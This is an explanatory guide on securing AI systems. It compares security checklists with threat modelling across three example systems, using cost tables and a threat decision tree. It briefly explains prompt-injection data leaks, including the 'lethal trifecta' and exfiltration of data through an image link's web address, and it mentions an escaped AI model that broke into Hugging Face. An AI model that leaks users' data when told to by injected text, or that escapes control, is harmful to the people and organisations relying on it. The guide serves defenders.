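The certified group makes 80% fewer claims, even though the certificate does nothing. This result requires a tenfold difference between careful and careless organisations. Explaining the 92% figure in the same way would require at least a 12.5-fold difference, so the scheme probably does prevent some claims. Offering free certification to a random half of the organisations that apply would show how many.

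Even a large effect would not show that a list works equally well for machine learning, because machine-learning systems have less in common than offices do. The five areas cover things nearly every office has, such as an internet connection and staff accounts.

### The case against

A checklist can include defences for entry points that a system doesn't have. The AI Exchange's guide mentions "many cases of protections in place for threats that effectively don't matter". Its example is a team that guards against attackers reconstructing its training data from the model, although the data isn't sensitive.

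Checklists also seldom help a team decide how to spend its budget. ETSI doesn't rank its principles or estimate what they cost. OWASP ranks its risks for applications in general, so poisoning is fifth whether a team trains on strangers' text or trains nothing. A team that works down a list may also adopt two defences that conflict, like the watermark and private training described earlier.

A checklist can also lead people to tick boxes instead of thinking. A tick records that a defence exists, but not how well it works. The prompt-injection detector with an effectiveness of 11% would get the same tick as a refund limit that no attacker can persuade the system to exceed. And if every company installs the same filter to satisfy the same list, an attacker who learns to beat it at one company can beat it at all of them.

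Current checklists, as their supporters can point out, already deal with much of this, but the conditions they include bring back the work that a list was supposed to save. ETSI's third principle requires threat modelling and calls for operators to weigh the cost of each defence. Its provision on limiting access through an API applies only to developers who offer one. The AI Act uses the qualifier "where appropriate". A team without a specialist will struggle with an instruction like "analyse threats and manage security risks", even if it can follow "publish a hash".

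### One list, three systems

The following comparison applies one list of eight defences to three systems:

- A forecaster predicts how much stock a retailer will need and places the orders. The retailer trains it on its own sales records, and no outsider can query it.
- A ranker, the shop's own model, retrains each week on reviews from the public.
- An assistant answers questions from a company's staff. The company downloaded the model and hasn't trained it further. It reads web pages and internal documents, and it can send email.

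The expected loss from attacks is $12,000 a year for the forecaster, $30,000 for the ranker and $20,000 for the assistant. The table shows how much of that loss each defence would remove if the team bought only that defence. The ranker's main figures come from the shop's earlier examples, and the rest are invented. For simplicity, each defence's cost, including lost accuracy and friction, is the same for every system.

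| Defence | Cost | Forecaster | Ranker | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure logins and minimal staff access | $1,500 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Signatures and hashes | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Filter on training data | $4,000 | $1,000 | $9,600 | $0 |
| Limits on outside accounts | $2,500 | $0 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Robust training | $26,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Private training | $8,000 | $0 | $500 | $0 |
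| Versioned data and models, with rollback | $1,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Limits on what the model can do | $1,500 | $2,000 | $0 | $12,000 |

For the forecaster, secure logins come first, because the most likely attacker is an employee, or someone with an employee's login, who inflates past sales so that the retailer orders too much from a favoured supplier. Rollback undoes the damage, and requiring a manager to approve unusually large orders limits it. A filter would mostly catch typing errors. Limits on outside accounts and robust training don't help, because outsiders have no accounts and can't send the model disguised inputs.

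The ranker's most valuable defences are the filter and the account limits, because strangers write its training data. The two overlap, as they did in the shop's budget. Limiting what the model can do has no value here because the model only ranks reviews.

The assistant's team has no training data to filter, and its attackers write web pages instead of opening accounts. The most worthwhile defence by far is to limit what the assistant can do, for example by letting it email only colleagues. The next is to check the model's hash, which would expose an altered copy like those on Hugging Face.

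All eight defences together cost $45,000 a year, which is more than any of the three systems could lose. Robust and private training account for most of that cost. A hospital might put private training near the top of its list, but it isn't worth the cost for any of these three systems.

A shorter list without those two would cost $11,000. It would suit the ranker well, with only $1,500 spent on a useless defence. The forecaster's team would spend $6,500 on a filter and account limits that together remove $1,000 of risk, and the assistant's team would spend $7,500 on three defences that together remove $500. Of the eight defences, only secure logins and hashes pay for themselves in all three systems, which supports limiting a common list to those two.

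### Questions that shorten a catalogue

A team can also start from a long catalogue and delete whatever doesn't apply. The AI Exchange has a decision tree for this. Each question leads to one or more threats, and each threat to a set of defences. These are the main questions, with answers for the three systems:

| Question | Threat if the answer is yes | Forecaster | Ranker | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
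| Is it a generative model that reads untrusted text? | Prompt injection | No | No | Yes |
| Does the team train or fine-tune the model? | Poisoning of the team's data or model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does a supplier train the model? | A poisoned model from the supplier | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the system add stored documents or instructions to the input? | Tampering with what it adds | No | No | Yes |
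| Does the team run the model itself? | Tampering with the live model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the model classify things? | Evasion | No | Yes | No |
| Does the team train on sensitive data? | Leaks of training data | Yes | No | No |
| Is the live input sensitive? | Leaks of input | Yes | No | Yes |

The original question about who trains the model allows only one answer. The table splits it because the ranker's supplier trains the language model and the shop then trains it further. Another question is whether the model can trigger actions, which makes existing threats more harmful without adding a new one. Every team should also guard against people who overload the system.

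The team then asks whether each remaining threat would do real harm, and whether anyone has a reason to carry it out. The AI Exchange gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph. Evasion is possible, but a patient normally gains nothing from a wrong diagnosis. However, a patient might paint on a rash to claim compensation from a restaurant.

The AI Exchange uses a test called the "lethal trifecta" for data leaks through prompt injection. An attacker needs to get text in front of the model, and the model needs access to sensitive data and a way to send it out. If any of these is missing, this kind of leak can't happen. The assistant has all three, so its team might remove its email tool. But that may not be enough, because an attacker could instruct the assistant to include an image link in its answer, with the sensitive data in the web address. When the employee's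 device loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server.

The tree covers only threats to the AI parts of a system, so it would miss the easiest attack on the shop, which is to use a stolen login. The AI Exchange tells teams to use its material as an extension of their ordinary security programme.

### What the supplier does and what the team does

Once a team knows its threats, it has to settle who will deal with each. The AI Exchange distinguishes three arrangements:

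| Arrangement | The supplier's work | The team's work |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier hosts the model | Training and running the model | The application, prompts, retrieved documents, logins, tool permissions, handling of outputs, and monitoring |
| The team runs a supplier's model | Training the model | All of the above, plus choosing the model, checking the file, and securing and updating the servers |
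| The team trains or adapts a model | Any base model | All of the above, plus the training data, the training process, testing, and the decision to release |

One product can combine all three, so the AI Exchange advises recording the arrangement for each component.

Making a supplier responsible for a defence doesn't guarantee that the supplier will implement it. The AI Exchange warns that model providers are usually not very open about their security. A team should make each defence it can't implement itself a requirement for the supplier, and ask for evidence that the requirement is met. If the supplier doesn't provide it, the team can accept the risk, add its own defences or find another supplier.

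The assistant's team may have nobody to ask, because people who upload free models don't sign contracts with those who download them. ETSI requires operators who use a poorly documented model to record their reasons, assess the risk and add defences to reduce it. For the assistant, those defences are mostly tests before use and limits on what the model can do.

### NIST's overlays

NIST is working on a similar compromise. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security measures for all kinds of computer system, and its baselines are selections from that catalogue. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of measures with guidance on using them.

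NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, one each for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The title changed on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

Progress has been slow. NIST aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models. The project page still listed nothing newer when NIST updated it in October.

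The five categories would help the assistant's team, since the overlays for generative assistants and single agents should leave out much that doesn't apply. They would help less in distinguishing the forecaster from the ranker. Both are predictive models that their owners train, so both would get the same overlay, even though strangers supply the training data for one and employees supply it for the other. Unless the finished overlay distinguishes systems by who can write to the training data, each team will still have to shorten it. NIST allows for this by letting organisations use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply.

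### The limits of threat modelling

One problem with threat modelling is the time it takes. The student teams in the STRIDE study spent about 25 hours each, which at $80 an hour is $2,000. For the forecaster, the analysis would be worth the cost, because the shorter list would save $6,500 a year and give up only $1,000 of protection. For a system with only $1,000 a year at risk, the analysis would cost as much as two years of attacks, so it would be better to use a short list instead.

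A threat model also leaves out any threat that nobody on the team imagines. Few companies would have listed the escaped AI model that broke into Hugging Face. A list written by other people can help if the team reads it after doing its own search. A team that reads the list first may stop looking once it reaches the last item.

A team can't consider every sequence of actions an agent might take. An agent that takes ten steps, with a choice of four tools at each, can follow 4¹⁰ sequences, or more than a million. The AI Exchange concludes that teams need limits that apply while the agent is running, enforced by the surrounding software and not by instructions to the model. A daily limit on refunds, for example, applies whichever sequence the agent follows.

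Threat models also go out of date quickly. Eight of the ten risks on OWASP's LLM list changed rank between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Some of these changes came from the new ranking method, but excessive agency rose from sixth to third largely because companies had given their models more tools.

### When to reopen a threat model

ETSI requires developers and operators to deal with the risks from any new or changed setting, and recommends regular reviews as well. The AI Exchange warns that a change to a model, prompt, document source, tool or threshold can make earlier test results invalid. In practice, these changes should reopen the threat model:

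| Change | What to look at again |
|---|---|
| A new source of training data, or new people who can add to it | Poisoning |
| A new supplier or a new version of a model | The supplier's evidence, and the team's own tests |
| A new tool or permission for an agent | Every source of text that could trigger it |
| A new prompt, threshold or filter setting | Tests of the defences that depend on it |
| Outsiders can query the model, or can see more of its output | Evasion, model extraction and membership inference |
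| A new defence | Conflicts with the existing ones, and the attacker's next cheapest route |
| An attack on this system or a similar one | Likelihoods |
| The system becomes more valuable to attack, or attacks get cheaper | Likelihoods and the ranking of defences |

The team does not have to start over each time. If the shop gives its refund agent a fifth tool, the team has to check only three new pairs of source and tool.

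A small change in how the business operates can change which defences it needs, though. If the retailer lets its suppliers upload their own sales figures to improve the forecasts, outsiders can write to the training data, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The filter and the account limits, which were a waste of money before, may now be worth buying.

Some changes happen without the team deciding anything. A supplier can update a hosted model overnight, so the team should ask for advance notice and, where possible, stay on a fixed version until it has repeated its tests. Prices on the criminal market also change unannounced. Scheduled reviews, perhaps every six months for the ranker and once a year for the forecaster, give the team a chance to notice.
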